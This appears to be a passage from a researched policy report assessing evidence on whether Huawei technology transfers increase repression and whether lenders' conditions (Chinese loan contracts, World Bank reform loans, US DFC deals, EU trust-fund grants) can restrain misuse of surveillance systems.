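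The experts may also assume that repression has risen in countries where they see a large Chinese presence. To check this, Carter and Carter tested whether other kinds of Chinese engagement went with similar increases, and reported no evidence that they did. But in their own results for autocracies, above-average Chinese official finance went with a rise of 0.309 in monitoring and 0.186 in arrests, both significant at the 5% level and not far below the figures for Huawei. The experts may be reacting to China's presence, Chinese money of any kind may help governments that are tightening control, or the same countries may have received both. Filtering and shutdowns rose clearly more after Huawei transfers than after other Chinese finance, so the findings on them are again firmer.

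Carter and Carter also replaced V-Dem's scores with those of Freedom House, a US organisation that rates internet freedom out of 100. Autocracies that received at least $1 million lost 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Their scores fell for respecting users' rights but not for limits on content, the category that covers blocked websites. The test is weak because the sample has only about 300 country-years, and it does not confirm the rise in filtering.

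Carter and Carter ran a last pair of tests on the artificial countries themselves. They first hid some years before each transfer, predicted them, and found no detectable gap between prediction and reality, with p-values from 0.43 to 0.95. They then ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data show that any gap is small, and treated p-values of 0.16 to 0.33 as reassuring. In an equivalence test, however, a low p-value is the evidence that the gap is small, so these results don't prove the predictions are sound, though they may be.

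Huawei transfers probably made it easier for autocracies to block websites and shut down the internet. It is much less certain whether they also led to more monitoring and arrests.

### Courts, press and civil society

Carter and Carter explain the difference between regimes in two ways. Autocrats fear mass protest, so they have more reason to use the equipment for control, while elected leaders gain more from faster internet connections. Democracies also have courts, legislatures, journalists and campaigners who can catch and punish abuse.

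Costa Rica is the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei transfers. In 2018 its president, Carlos Alvarado, quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from other public bodies. When this came out, prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned and Alvarado closed the unit. Uganda's constitution also guarantees privacy, but its government ignored the guarantee and later passed laws giving itself more latitude.

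To see which institutions matter, Carter and Carter looked only at democracies and let the effect of a transfer vary with the strength of one institution at a time. For social media monitoring and the rule of law, their result amounts to

```
effect of a transfer = 1.426 - 1.780 x R
```

In a democracy that scores 0.5 on V-Dem's rule-of-law index, which runs from 0 to 1, a transfer raises monitoring by about 0.54, more than the average effect in autocracies. At 0.8 the effect is roughly zero. Above 0.8 the estimate is negative, but this may only reflect the model's assumption that the relationship is linear. The pattern is similar for freedom of association and journalists' freedom from harassment, and weaker for the fairness of elections. Elections may therefore do less to prevent abuse than judges and reporters who can act between them.

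These estimates can't show which institution matters most. Countries with independent courts usually have a free press too, so each measure partly reflects the others. V-Dem's experts also rate both the institutions and the repression, and an expert who knows that police arrest bloggers will probably give the country a lower score for its treatment of journalists.

Few of the democracies that received most of the equipment were among the strongest. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, reports that Freedom House rates only Costa Rica as "Free" among the twenty largest recipients. The finding of no clear effect in democracies is therefore an average over countries where courts work well and countries where they work badly.

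### From the internet to the street

None of the four outcomes measures how police use cameras. Communications projects make up 90% of the value of the transfers, and many of them are ordinary telephone and data networks. These networks can include devices that inspect and block internet traffic. Researchers have found Huawei devices of this kind in 72 countries, and governments in at least 18 of those have used them for censorship. The firmest results, on filtering and shutdowns, are what one would expect from this equipment, and both can occur in a city without cameras.

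Some of the projects include cameras, and Carter and Carter suspect that safe city systems are more dangerous than projects such as training for university students. But Huawei discloses too little about its contracts for them to separate the two kinds of project. Their data also end in 2017, before Huawei's safe city systems spread from 230 cities in 2018 to 700 in 2019. The typical transfer was worth $1.2 million, a small fraction of the loans for Mauritius or Burkina Faso.

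The best evidence on face recognition comes from inside China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines purchases by local police and reports of protests, public demands and threats. Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest, and because of this selection problem, comparing cities with more and less of it would have been misleading. The study instead uses thunder, rain and wind, which affect how likely people are to gather on a given day and which police can't control. If face recognition suppresses unrest, weather that usually brings people out should have less effect where police already have a lot of the technology.

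Where police had one standard deviation more face-recognition contracts, weather favorable to protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. This estimate narrowly misses significance at the 5% level in the simplest model but reaches it after controlling for population. The reduction was about 60% where police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and AI bought by other government departments had no detectable effect.

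The weather is close to random, but the police's earlier purchases are not, so some unmeasured feature of well-equipped cities could explain part of the result. The counts of unrest also come from news reports, and coverage might decline where police control improves. Even so, this is better evidence that face recognition adds to a government's power than any available for an importing country. It also means a loan for ordinary cameras may matter much less than one for the software that recognises people in the footage.

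How far the result applies to other countries depends on their police forces' data and technical staff. China has plenty of technicians and, according to Carter and Carter, a facial database covering every adult. The software can identify only protesters whose photographs are already in its database, and governments elsewhere have sometimes bought digital tools that they then struggled to use.

### Fewer protests, fewer crimes?

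Effective repression can be hard to see. After buying face recognition, Chinese police hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. An MIT economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) warned that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because their technology discourages unrest before it starts. Counts of beatings or street arrests could then fall while repression grew. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) suggests other signs to look for. In his theory, digital surveillance lets a dictator identify committed opponents, so the government can target them and has less need to keep everyone else content with public spending. He therefore predicts more targeted repression and less redistribution as surveillance improves, and Carter and Carter cite China as a case of both.

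Studies of importing countries have found no such fall in protest. Carter and Carter estimated that autocracies had about 0.9 fewer protests a year after a transfer of at least $1 million, but the standard error was 1.0, so the data are consistent with a modest fall, no change or a small rise. They ran this test to rule out the possibility that better networks caused protests, which in turn caused repression.

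Some researchers doubt that Chinese money makes governments more repressive. Carter and Carter cite an earlier study by Gehring, Kaplan and Wong that found no evidence that Chinese engagement fuels state repression. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) accepts that some concern about safe city projects comes from real cases of abuse, but argues that much of it rests on untested assumptions. The finding on Chinese engagement in general could still be consistent with telecommunications equipment increasing repression, because railways and ports could leave it unchanged.

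The evidence that cameras reduce crime is modest. A review of 40 years of research found that crime fell by 13% in areas with closed-circuit cameras, according to Security Boulevard's *China is Fueling Surveillance Technology Adoption in Latin America* (2025). That research covers countries such as Britain and South Korea, where police respond to what the cameras show.

Suppliers have claimed much more. *Counting the economic benefit of safe cities* (Gibson 2016) reports that a Huawei executive told a company event in Nairobi that the city's crime rate had fallen by as much as 60% in a year. In Islamabad, where Huawei finished a system of 1,950 cameras in 2016 at a cost of about $100 million, total crime rose by 33% in 2018. A legislative committee reported that half the cameras were out of order, according to BloombergQuint's *Huawei's Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*.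 Neither crime figure has a comparison city, so neither shows whether the cameras affected crime.

### Whose institutions matter

If Carter and Carter are right about institutions, the same equipment can come with a rights norm in one country and without it in another, depending mostly on the recipient's courts and press. That weakens any claim that a state protects rights abroad simply by being the seller. But their study covers only Huawei and doesn't compare it with Ericsson or Nokia. They argue that Huawei is distinctive because general growth in internet and telephone use did not go with more repression. An autocracy might still have used another company's network in much the same way, as Iran could with the interception equipment it bought from Nokia Siemens Networks. The supplier's own influence is therefore still unknown.

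The study doesn't isolate the effect of financing either. AidData tracks development finance, so its data would not normally include equipment that a government bought with cash, and some countries in the comparison group had probably bought Huawei equipment that way. Carter and Carter argue that such gaps make their estimates too low, which is likely if the equipment has similar effects however a government pays for it.

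Given these results, a lender can judge risk better from the recipient's institutions than from whether the country is called a democracy. The results also point to a problem with clauses that permit only lawful surveillance. Abuse is less likely, even without such a clause, in countries where judges and journalists can enforce it. Elsewhere, the lender would have to investigate abuse and enforce the clause from abroad.

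## When a lender's conditions on conduct work

Enforcing a clause from abroad depends on the last three premises of the leverage argument: the lender sees a breach, acts on it in time and has no rival offering the same system without the clause. Researchers have tested versions of these premises for decades, mostly by studying loans that required economic reforms and aid meant to encourage democracy.

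### The recipient's calculation

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A government that would gain from misusing a system keeps a condition against misuse only if

```
p x q x V > M
```

Here p is the chance that the lender notices the misuse, and q is the chance that it then acts. V is what the government would lose if the lender acted, and M is what the government gains from the misuse.

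Suppose that p is 0.5, q is 0.4 and M is $15 million, and that the lender provides a $100 million grant in five equal payments. After the first payment, $80 million remains, so the expected loss from misuse is 0.5 × 0.4 × 80, or $16 million. This is more than M, so the government keeps the condition. After the second payment, the expected loss falls to $12 million, which is less than M, and the government gains by breaking the condition.

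A loan gives the lender less leverage than a grant would, because a borrower that loses the loan also avoids the repayments and so loses only the part that amounts to a gift. If the grant element is 50%, V is half as large and the expected loss is $10 million even before the first payment, so the condition fails from the start.

| Payments made | Grant: expected loss ($ million) | Loan | Loan with early-repayment clause |
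|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the lender may demand the whole balance at once if the borrower breaks the condition. *How China Lends*, a study by Gelpern, Horn and colleagues of 100 contracts between Chinese state lenders and governments, warns that such clauses could give the lenders influence over borrowers' policies. The borrower can also lose the cheap terms on money it has already spent, so V stays at $50 million after the lender's final payment instead of falling to zero. In this example the expected loss is still too small to deter a breach.

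A sudden demand for cash may do more damage than that, because it can push a government into default and frighten its other creditors. If default would cost the borrower another $40 million, the expected loss rises to $18 million and the condition holds throughout. But default also hurts the lender, which may never get its money back and will therefore hesitate to make the demand. If that hesitation lowers q from 0.4 to 0.3, the expected loss falls to $13.5 million and the condition fails again.

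The threat of demanding full repayment also weakens as the borrower repays. On the terms of the Mauritius loan, having to repay everything at once would cost a borrower whose alternative is a loan at 10% about 58% of the loan's face value at the start, 36% when the grace period ends and 7% after fifteen years. Police may still be using the command centre in year fifteen, when the lender has almost no leverage left.

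When the remaining payments are too small to deter misuse, the prospect of further loans can make up the difference. In the grant example, the government would keep the condition after the second payment if misuse also put at risk future deals worth more than $15 million to it. After the fifth payment, those deals would have to be worth more than $75 million. A lender that expects to finance the next upgrade might have this influence, but one that finances a single project and leaves does not.

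The model leaves out two things that matter for surveillance. One is that M changes over time. Identifying protesters may be worth little to a government in a quiet year and a great deal in a year when protests could bring it down. If M rose to $120 million, even a lender certain to notice the misuse and cancel the entire grant could not deter it. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies tend to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, which is when a clause would be weakest.

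The other is that the finance ministry loses the money, while the interior ministry or the intelligence service benefits from the misuse. A security chief who does not answer to the finance minister may care very little about V.

### Reform loans that paid out anyway

In the 1980s the World Bank began lending to governments in return for policy changes such as cutting a budget deficit or removing trade barriers. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examines 220 reform programmes backed by these loans between 1980 and 1995. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to its board and not to its managers, had judged whether each reform took place. Of the 182 programmes with nearly complete data, 36% had failed.

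Failed loans had about as many conditions as successful ones, 44 on average against 45, so a lack of conditions does not explain the failures. The two kinds of loan were also similar in size, at $153 million and $160 million. Bank staff spent more time supervising the failures, 101 weeks against 69.

Staff may have worked harder on loans that were already going wrong, so this gap is weak evidence of whether supervision helps. Dollar and Svensson therefore used a technique called instrumental variables. They considered only the differences in staff time that could be predicted from factors such as the region, the country's population and the size of the loan, which they argued do not affect whether the reform succeeds. On this measure, neither preparation nor supervision had a detectable effect.

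Domestic politics predicted the results much better. A recently elected government had about a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an unelected leader who had been in power for 13 years. Political instability and deep ethnic division lowered the chances. Dollar and Svensson concluded that donors should look for governments that already want to reform, because donors cannot create such governments.

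The evidence that lenders' efforts make no difference is weaker than this advice implies. The adjusted estimate for supervision is −0.869, with a standard error that works out at about 1.3, so the data are consistent with a substantial benefit or a substantial harm. The estimate for preparation fell from 0.966 to 0.323 after the adjustment, but its standard error is also about 1.3, so the original figure remains quite plausible. This problem is common. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) replicated a main result from each of 67 published articles and found that many had probably understated their uncertainty.

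The study also has no loans without conditions to compare with. Dollar and Svensson say they cannot tell whether conditional lending makes reform more likely than no lending at all. Conditional lending might, for instance, help a government that sincerely wants reform by making it harder to back out.

The evidence that bears most directly on the leverage argument comes from earlier work by Svensson, which the paper cites. Almost all of these loans paid out in full, even when governments had not met the conditions. Outsiders could often see the breach, since anyone can check whether a company is still state-owned. In the model's terms, p was high, but q was so close to zero that the conditions could deter very little.

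Governments learned that a lender may keep paying after they break their promises. In *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, Collier (2001) reports that Kenya's government obtained World Bank aid five times within 15 years by promising the same change to its farm policy, and that one condition appeared in seven of eight successive policy papers for Malawi. Collier directed the Bank's research group at the time and was arguing for a new approach, so he had some reason to make the old one look bad. But the Kenyan record is hard to explain if the government expected the Bank to stop paying.

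### Why lenders keep paying

Villanger (2003) asks why a government that badly needs aid would defy donors who could cut it off. One answer is that the government doubts the donors will do so.

A lender wants to be repaid, and a government that loses its next payment is less likely to keep repaying its last loan, so an official who punishes a breach endangers the lender's own money. Collier cites a study by Svensson that found payments depended more on how indebted a country was than on whether it had met its conditions. Other interests also influence lending. Another study he cites found that, in the early 1990s, the International Monetary Fund was more likely to approve loans for countries whose votes at the United Nations moved towards those of the United States, though Collier notes that this has more than one possible explanation.

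Budgets also give donors a reason to pay out even when conditions are not met. Svensson (2003) notes in *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it?* that donors usually promise money to a particular country in advance, so if the country breaks its word, the donor has no better use lined up for the money. A former chief economist of the Swedish aid agency, quoted by Dollar and Svensson, said that boards and parliaments notice unspent money and may cut the next year's allocation. He added that by the time anyone evaluates a project, most of the people responsible have moved to other jobs. The people who pay for the aid cannot easily correct this because they live and vote in a different country from those it is meant to help, as Svensson (2006) observes in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*.

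All of this research concerns aid agencies and development banks. A lender that finances its own country's exports probably has even less reason to withhold payment. The bank pays the supplier, so stopping a payment hurts a company at home before it hurts the ministry abroad, and one of the bank's purposes is to help that company win orders. The bank has also usually paid before the police can misuse anything. The five-payment grant example therefore favors the argument that lenders have leverage, because it assumes that most of the money is still unpaid when misuse becomes possible.

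Svensson's remedy is to promise the money to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. A donor can then penalise one country by spending the money on another, without losing any of its budget. An exporting state could do this with upgrades to camera networks in, say, six countries, paying first for those where an outside audit found the fewest improper searches. The supplier would sell the same amount of equipment in total, so it would have no reason to lobby against the penalty. The scheme still needs audits the lender can trust and a lender willing to disappoint an ally.

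### Evidence that aid has improved rights

The most careful evidence in favour of leverage comes from the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet. The presidency passes to a different state every six months. The state that holds it from July to December, when the Council settles the next year's budget, can steer more aid to its former colonies. The rotation is fixed in advance and does not depend on events in those colonies.

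Carnegie and Marinov (2017), in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*, separated the effect of aid from the reasons for giving it by estimating how much extra aid a country received because its former coloniser had held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. That extra aid went with better scores for rights and democracy the following year, but the gains were short-lived.

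That is roughly what the model predicts, since money influences a government only while more may be coming. Other explanations also fit. For example, the extra aid may have paid for courts or election officials whose funding then ran out. The study measures the effect of more money, which could have come through the conditions attached to European aid or in other ways.

*Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation* (Iannantuoni, 2021), a preliminary conference paper, found the evidence narrower than it had seemed. Not every former coloniser gave its old colonies more aid when it presided, and not every former colony gained. A poster on the same work, which covers 1987 to 2006, found limited evidence of an increase, and only among former French colonies. Rights improved on the index that Carnegie and Marinov had used, but not on a second measure of human rights protection, and there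 was no significant effect on democracy. The positive result therefore seems to depend on a fairly small group of countries and on how one measures rights.

How credible the threat is also depends on world politics. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that during the Cold War Western donors could not convincingly threaten to cut off African governments they needed as allies against the Soviet Union. He reanalysed an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa and found that its small positive link between aid and democracy held only after the Cold War. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, supports him in part. It finds that, on average, aid was associated with less democratic change only during the Cold War, but that autocracies of particular strategic importance could still use aid to resist change afterwards.

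The end of the Cold War is an awkward test because several things changed at once. Donors became freer to act, which raises q in the model. Recipients lost Moscow as an alternative, which raises V. Protest movements in many African countries were also demanding elections, regardless of what donors did. Dunning's explanation is plausible, but timing alone cannot separate it from the other explanations.

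If he is right about strategic importance, a state that finances a foreign government's AI systems partly to keep it away from a rival power will be reluctant to punish that government. Corwin (2023), in *Coercive and catalytic strategies for human rights promotion*, finds very wide variation in whether donors respond to severe abuses at all.

Closer supervision may help. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) compares technical assistance, which donors monitor more closely, with other kinds of aid. It argues that the closer monitoring left African rulers with less money to reward their supporters, and that rulers with no other source of money had to concede political rights to their opponents. On this account, the monitoring worked without anyone having to punish a breach afterwards.

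Recent work has not settled the matter. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in a policy brief for V-Dem, conclude that aid meant specifically for democracy can strengthen it, and advise donors to combine it with conditions and monitoring and to channel it through civil society. *Foreign Aid for Human Rights* (2026), a study of 121 countries from 2002 to 2021, starts from the view that the influence of Western aid on human rights "remains largely unknown". These positions are compatible because most aid does not go to parliaments, courts or campaigners, and neither do loans for police equipment.

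### When another lender is available

A government that breaks a condition loses only the funding it cannot replace. In the grant example, after the first payment, the government was $1 million better off meeting the condition than breaking it. If a rival lender would replace just over $5 million of the remaining $80 million, the government would be better off breaking it.

China has been the main alternative for many governments since the 2000s, and its lenders rarely ask for policy reforms. Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, examined 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached 15% fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. With a one-point increase, a country that would otherwise have faced 45 conditions would face about 38. Maroof, in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World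 Bank Conditionality*, separated the conditions a borrower must meet to be paid from markers of progress, and also found that China was affecting the Bank's approach to African countries in particular.

Clark and Dolan, by contrast, found that Chinese aid had no effect on how strict the World Bank's conditions were. The dispute is partly about measurement. Counting conditions gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as an order to free the courts from political control, and Winter, Cormier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* for moving away from such counts.

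McLean, in *Negotiating over Transparency*, offers a way to reconcile the findings, which is that governments object to some conditions more than others. A rule about energy efficiency costs money, while one that strengthens judges or opens the budget to scrutiny could drive a ruler from power, so a government with another lender will use its bargaining power to resist the second kind. McLean found that borrowers that shared China's foreign policy positions and received more Chinese aid accepted fewer of these politically sensitive conditions. But such governments may already have been more hostile to scrutiny, which would produce the same pattern without any bargaining.

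A rule on who may search police footage is a politically sensitive condition. If McLean is right, competition between lenders would remove rights conditions like this from a surveillance deal but leave conditions on reliability or maintenance largely intact.

Rival lenders can also weaken a condition after the recipient has signed it. McLean cites Li (2017) and Watkins (2022) as finding that governments with access to Chinese money have less reason to comply with Western donors' terms. Watkins's study is more comparable to a surveillance deal because it covers agreements for individual World Bank projects rather than promises to reform a whole economy.

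These studies mostly describe a period when Chinese lending was growing. Chinese lending to Africa has since fallen sharply, so borrowing from China may now be a less attractive alternative than Hernandez's figures suggest. Governments buying cameras have other options, though. Zambia had South Korean and British money as well as Chinese, and a government that wants a modest system can pay a less demanding supplier from its own budget.

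### From budgets and elections to cameras

Conditions on a single system have the advantage of being more precise than conditions on an economy. A contract can bar the police from running face recognition on footage of a demonstration without a judge's order. A government caught breaking that condition has less room to argue about what it promised than one that agreed to improve governance.

Misuse of exported AI is hard to detect. Election observers can watch a vote, and economists can look up an inflation rate, but a search of a face database leaves no trace outside the command centre. If the chance of noticing misuse were 5% instead of 50%, the expected loss after the first payment in the grant example would fall from $16 million to $1.6 million. At 5%, the lender would need to put $750 million at risk to deter misuse worth $15 million. End-use monitoring, which checks how the recipient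 uses the product after delivery, is meant to raise that chance. Better detection may not be enough, though, since many of the reform loans failed even when outsiders could see the breach.

Dollar and Svensson note that more preparation and supervision by World Bank staff was associated with better results in investment projects such as roads and dams, and a camera network is more like a road than a trade reform. But a government that borrows for a road wants the road to work. Supervision may therefore help carry a safety norm, since police also want cameras that do not fail, and perhaps a security norm, since no ministry wants foreign spies in its network. It is much less likely to carry a rights norm, where the lender asks the police to give up something they want.

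A lender can enforce conditions most easily before delivery. If it asks for something it can inspect, such as a working audit log or an independent body with a budget, its chance of noticing a failure is close to one, and it can refuse to ship without having to recover any money. If the chances of noticing a failure and acting on it (p and q) are both 0.9 and the whole $100 million grant is still unpaid, the expected loss from failing the condition is $81 million. Norway used this leverage when it suspended the Cellebrite delivery in 2018. The suspension produced a commitment on data security but could not hold the Serbian ministry to it later. Collier describes the same problem with reforms, which governments adopted for the money and dropped once they had it. Conditions settled before delivery should therefore favour things that are hard to undo.

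A condition on one system also does not restrict the police force's other tools. Economists note that a donor who pays for a school the government would have built anyway is in effect paying for whatever the government does with the money it saved. Misuse can shift in the same way, because a ministry can follow every rule on the financed cameras and identify protesters from telephone records instead.

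Conditions may have the most effect where someone inside the government already wants them. Collier reports on a study of ten African reform programmes, none of which achieved sustained reform because of the offer of aid. But once a government had begun to reform, committing publicly to two or three changes helped it tell its own officials what mattered, while long lists of conditions diluted the message. For a camera network, the insider could be a justice minister or data protection commissioner who wants limits on the police but lacks the power to impose them. A short clause in the loan agreement gives that official an argument to use in cabinet, and the official can check more easily than any bank whether the police obey it.

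## The conditions lenders have attached to technology

The conditions in loan contracts fall into four kinds. Repayment conditions protect the lender's money. Procurement conditions determine whose goods the money can buy. Exclusion conditions keep a rival country's suppliers out of the recipient's networks. Conditions on use limit what the recipient may do with the system. A clause on police searches, for example, can help a justice minister only if a lender has written one. The leverage argument depends on lenders asking for conditions on use, and the misuse argument depends on systems arriving without effective safeguards.

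### Chinese loan contracts

Gelpern and colleagues found their 100 Chinese contracts in debt registers, official gazettes and parliamentary websites. The contracts, with governments in 24 countries, date from 2000 to 2020 and are together worth $36.6 billion. The researchers compared them with 142 contracts that Cameroon had signed with 28 commercial, government and multilateral creditors, since no other developing country had published all its project loans. The sample is small, as Chinese lenders have signed more than 2,000 such agreements. But each bank uses its own standard form for all its borrowers, so the unseen contracts probably have similar terms.

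| Term | Chinese contracts | Cameroon's other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower must keep the terms secret | All those signed after 2014 | 2 of 142 |
| The borrower must keep money in a special account that secures the loan | 30% | 3 of 142 |
| The borrower must keep the debt out of joint renegotiation by government creditors | Almost three-quarters | – |
| Default on another lender's loan lets the bank demand full repayment | All from China Eximbank and China Development Bank | All commercial, about half of government, 10% of multilateral |
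| A significant change in law or policy lets the bank demand full repayment | More than 90% | – |
| The borrower bears the cost of changes in its environmental and labour rules | 30% | – |

Most of these terms concern repayment, and the special account is the strongest of them. If the borrower misses a payment, the bank can usually take what it is owed from the balance without going to court. *How China Collateralizes*, by Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, finds that almost half of China's lending to public borrowers in emerging and developing economies, about $420 billion in 57 countries, is secured, mostly by cash and income from commodities. Chinese lenders keep this security even when they make concessions. In August 2020 China Development Bank let Ecuador postpone $416.8 million of payments on an oil-backed loan, and AidData records that the agreement included minimum cash balances in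 accounts at the bank.

Other terms are political. The 2021 sample includes only eight China Development Bank contracts, but all of them let the bank demand full repayment if the borrower breaks off diplomatic relations with China. Four also let it do so if the government acts against the interests of "a PRC entity", which could mean almost any Chinese company in the borrowing country. Under those four, a government that removed a Chinese supplier from its camera network after a scandal could, on paper, have to repay an unrelated loan at once.

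The change-of-law clause could matter for surveillance too. Commercial lenders use similar clauses to protect themselves against new financial regulations. A law restricting face recognition might also count as a significant change, and a finance ministry short of cash might be reluctant to test this. Gelpern and colleagues did not systematically study how lenders enforce these terms, and they suggest that some may exist mainly to deter.

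The Chinese government has long described its lending as free of political conditions, on the principle that states should not interfere in each other's internal affairs. A clause about diplomatic relations is hard to reconcile with that description, but it protects China's own interests. The principle may well still govern how Chinese lenders treat a borrower's conduct towards its own people, so one would expect few conditions on how borrowers use the goods. The study cannot confirm this, because it coded terms on security, default, enforcement and secrecy and was not designed to find limits on use.

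Even if a contract contained a condition on how the technology is used, keeping the contract secret would weaken that condition. When a deal is weakly monitored, judges, reporters and opposition politicians are the people most likely to notice a breach, but they cannot hold the police to terms they have not seen.

Lenders routinely attach procurement conditions. China Eximbank has long asked that at least half of the goods and services bought with its concessional loans come from China, and Sinosure usually asks for 60%. AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot Chapter 3* adds that Chinese lenders offered to finance contracts without competitive bidding, which attracted governments that wanted to avoid Western donors' procedures. Open tenders make ministries publish what they want to buy before they sign, so without them journalists lose an early chance to ask what equipment such as cameras is for.

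### Safeguards for land and water

Chinese lenders have adopted environmental, social and governance safeguards, a type they once avoided. AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot* reports that 57% of Chinese-financed projects in low- and middle-income countries had strong formal safeguards of this type by 2021, up from almost none in 2000.

Trouble with earlier projects probably explains much of the change. AidData estimates that by 2000 China had financed 17 infrastructure projects, worth $420 million, with significant environmental, social or governance risks. By 2021 the total was 1,693 projects worth $470 billion, more than half the value of all the infrastructure China had financed. Yicai Global's *China's Evolving Lending to Middle- and Low-Income Countries* reports that in 2017 China's banking regulator required China Development Bank and China Eximbank to manage such risks more strictly.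 The share of projects with these risks then fell by a third between 2018 and 2021. The safeguards may not last, since AidData's *How Beijing is adapting the Belt and Road Initiative* found they weakened in 2022.

Lenders' conditions do not clearly cover surveillance. AidData's researchers count a project as risky if, for example, it is in a sensitive area, employs a contractor under sanctions or runs into serious difficulties before, during or after construction. A camera network could meet that definition. CEIEC, which built Ecuador's network, later came under US sanctions. But a safeguard against bad contractors does not restrict who searches the footage.

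Lenders also have a stronger financial motive to attach environmental safeguards than to restrict surveillance. A dam that floods villages can lead to protests, delays and default, so an environmental safeguard protects the loan. Police who use cameras against the opposition do not endanger repayment, and they may help keep the government that signed the loan in office. Still, the growth of environmental rules shows that Chinese banks will attach conditions to a borrower's domestic affairs when they have a reason to, which counts against a strict reading of non-interference.

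### American money to keep Chinese suppliers out

In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a government agency that lends to and invests in projects abroad, signed a framework agreement with Ecuador, mainly to refinance the country's debts to China. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, put the amount at up to $3.5 billion, while TXF News' *DFC and Ecuador sign $2.8bn deal to support projects, private investment* put it at $2.8 billion. DFC and a private financial institution would set up a company to buy oil and infrastructure assets from Ecuador's government, which would use the proceeds to pay its Chinese creditors.

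In return, Ecuador had to join the "Clean Network", according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in China Economic Review's *Ecuador's exporters caught between China and US after debt deal*. Under this State Department initiative, countries kept Chinese companies out of their telecommunications networks, especially 5G. The Ecuadorian newspaper Expreso noted that Huawei was already running 5G tests in Ecuador. DFC's chief executive, Adam Boehler, called the deal a "novel model" for ejecting China.

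Ecuador had joined the Clean Network in November 2020, two months before the signing, according to Peoples Dispatch, a left-wing news site that opposed the deal. If Ecuador joined to get the money, the United States got its side of the bargain before signing, when a lender's influence is greatest. Ecuador might also have joined anyway, to keep good relations with Washington.

DFC probably never provided the money. It described the framework as criteria for future investments it would consider financing. In Boston University's *Heine Comments on DFC-Ecuador Lending Agreement*, Jorge Heine, a former Chilean ambassador to China, stressed that it was not a final deal and urged the Biden administration to scrap it. In 2022 Ecuador was renegotiating its debts directly with the Chinese banks, so American money had evidently not replaced the Chinese loans.

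The condition also concerned mobile networks. The deal was meant to push out Chinese technology, but Ecuador's emergency camera system, the country's most controversial Chinese system, kept running with its Huawei cameras and Chinese software. The reported terms set no requirements for the people who watched the footage.

DFC offered a second loan of this kind in Ethiopia, where the government was opening its telephone market to competition. It agreed to lend up to $500 million to a consortium led by the British company Vodafone for a licence and a new mobile network. African Eye Report's *In Ethiopia, Vodafone Secures Up To $500m In Loans Amid Pandemic* called the loan conditional. The Kenyan news site Business Today quoted a DFC statement that the network would use "trusted technology", the phrase US officials commonly used for equipment from suppliers other than Huawei and ZTE.

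The effect of such a condition depends on what it covers. The consortium expected to invest more than $1 billion in total. If the condition applied only to DFC's money, the consortium could have spent that money on the licence and bought Chinese equipment with the rest. A condition on the consortium's whole network would have been much stricter, but it still would not have applied to Ethio Telecom, the state operator, which Chinese suppliers had already financed. AidData lists credits of $800 million from Huawei in 2013 and $300 million from ZTE in 2014.

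In May 2021, as the consortium won its licence, DFC paused its investments in Ethiopia. The US government had imposed sanctions over the war in Tigray, and TechCentral's *US sanctions complicate Vodafone consortium's Ethiopia entry* (2021) reported that the sanctions had put the loan in doubt. DFC later got special approval to make selected investments there, including this one, according to Money in Africa. It is unclear whether DFC ever paid out the loan, or which manufacturers' equipment the operator installed.

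This is a rare example of a public lender withholding money for technology because of a government's conduct, but that conduct was a war, unrelated to how anyone used a telephone network. If the aim was to influence the Ethiopian government, the pause also hit the wrong party. MIGA's *Safaricom Telecommunications Ethiopia*, a project page from the World Bank Group's investment guarantor, lists the consortium's members as a British state investor and companies from Kenya, South Africa, Britain and Japan. Washington then made an exception for the project. It may have had a commercial or development reason, but a lender that finances a network partly to exclude a rival harms its own strategic interests if it withdraws.

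Exclusion conditions carry a security norm at most. They do little to protect rights, because police can also intercept calls on European equipment, as happened in Iran.

### European grants for surveillance

The European Union pays for surveillance equipment mostly with grants, and its treaties commit it to promoting human rights abroad, so its contracts are the most likely to include conditions on use. Much of the money went through the EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa. The fund, set up in 2015 to address the causes of irregular migration, operated in 26 countries. Privacy International (2020), a British campaign group, estimated that between €121 million and €161 million of the fund's money went to security forces.

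Some of the largest technology projects were identity databases. The fund allocated €28 million to a national biometric system in Senegal and €30 million to one in Côte d'Ivoire. Both systems store physical features such as fingerprints. The donor wanted the Ivorian system used to identify Ivorians living irregularly in Europe and organise their return, and the project's stated aims included this from the start.

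Privacy International's *Here's how a well-connected security company is quietly building mass biometric databases* analyses documents on the Senegalese system, including a study of data protection law. Civipol, the contractor that prepared the plans, is 40% owned by the French state and partly owned by arms manufacturers, including Thales and Airbus. The study did not recommend extra protection for biometric data, although the EU's own law gives such data special protection. It proposed simpler formalities for the bodies that handle personal data. The only safeguard Privacy International found against linking the system to other databases was that the national data protection authority must approve each link. A deal can therefore include legal advice and still carry a weak version of the donor's norms.

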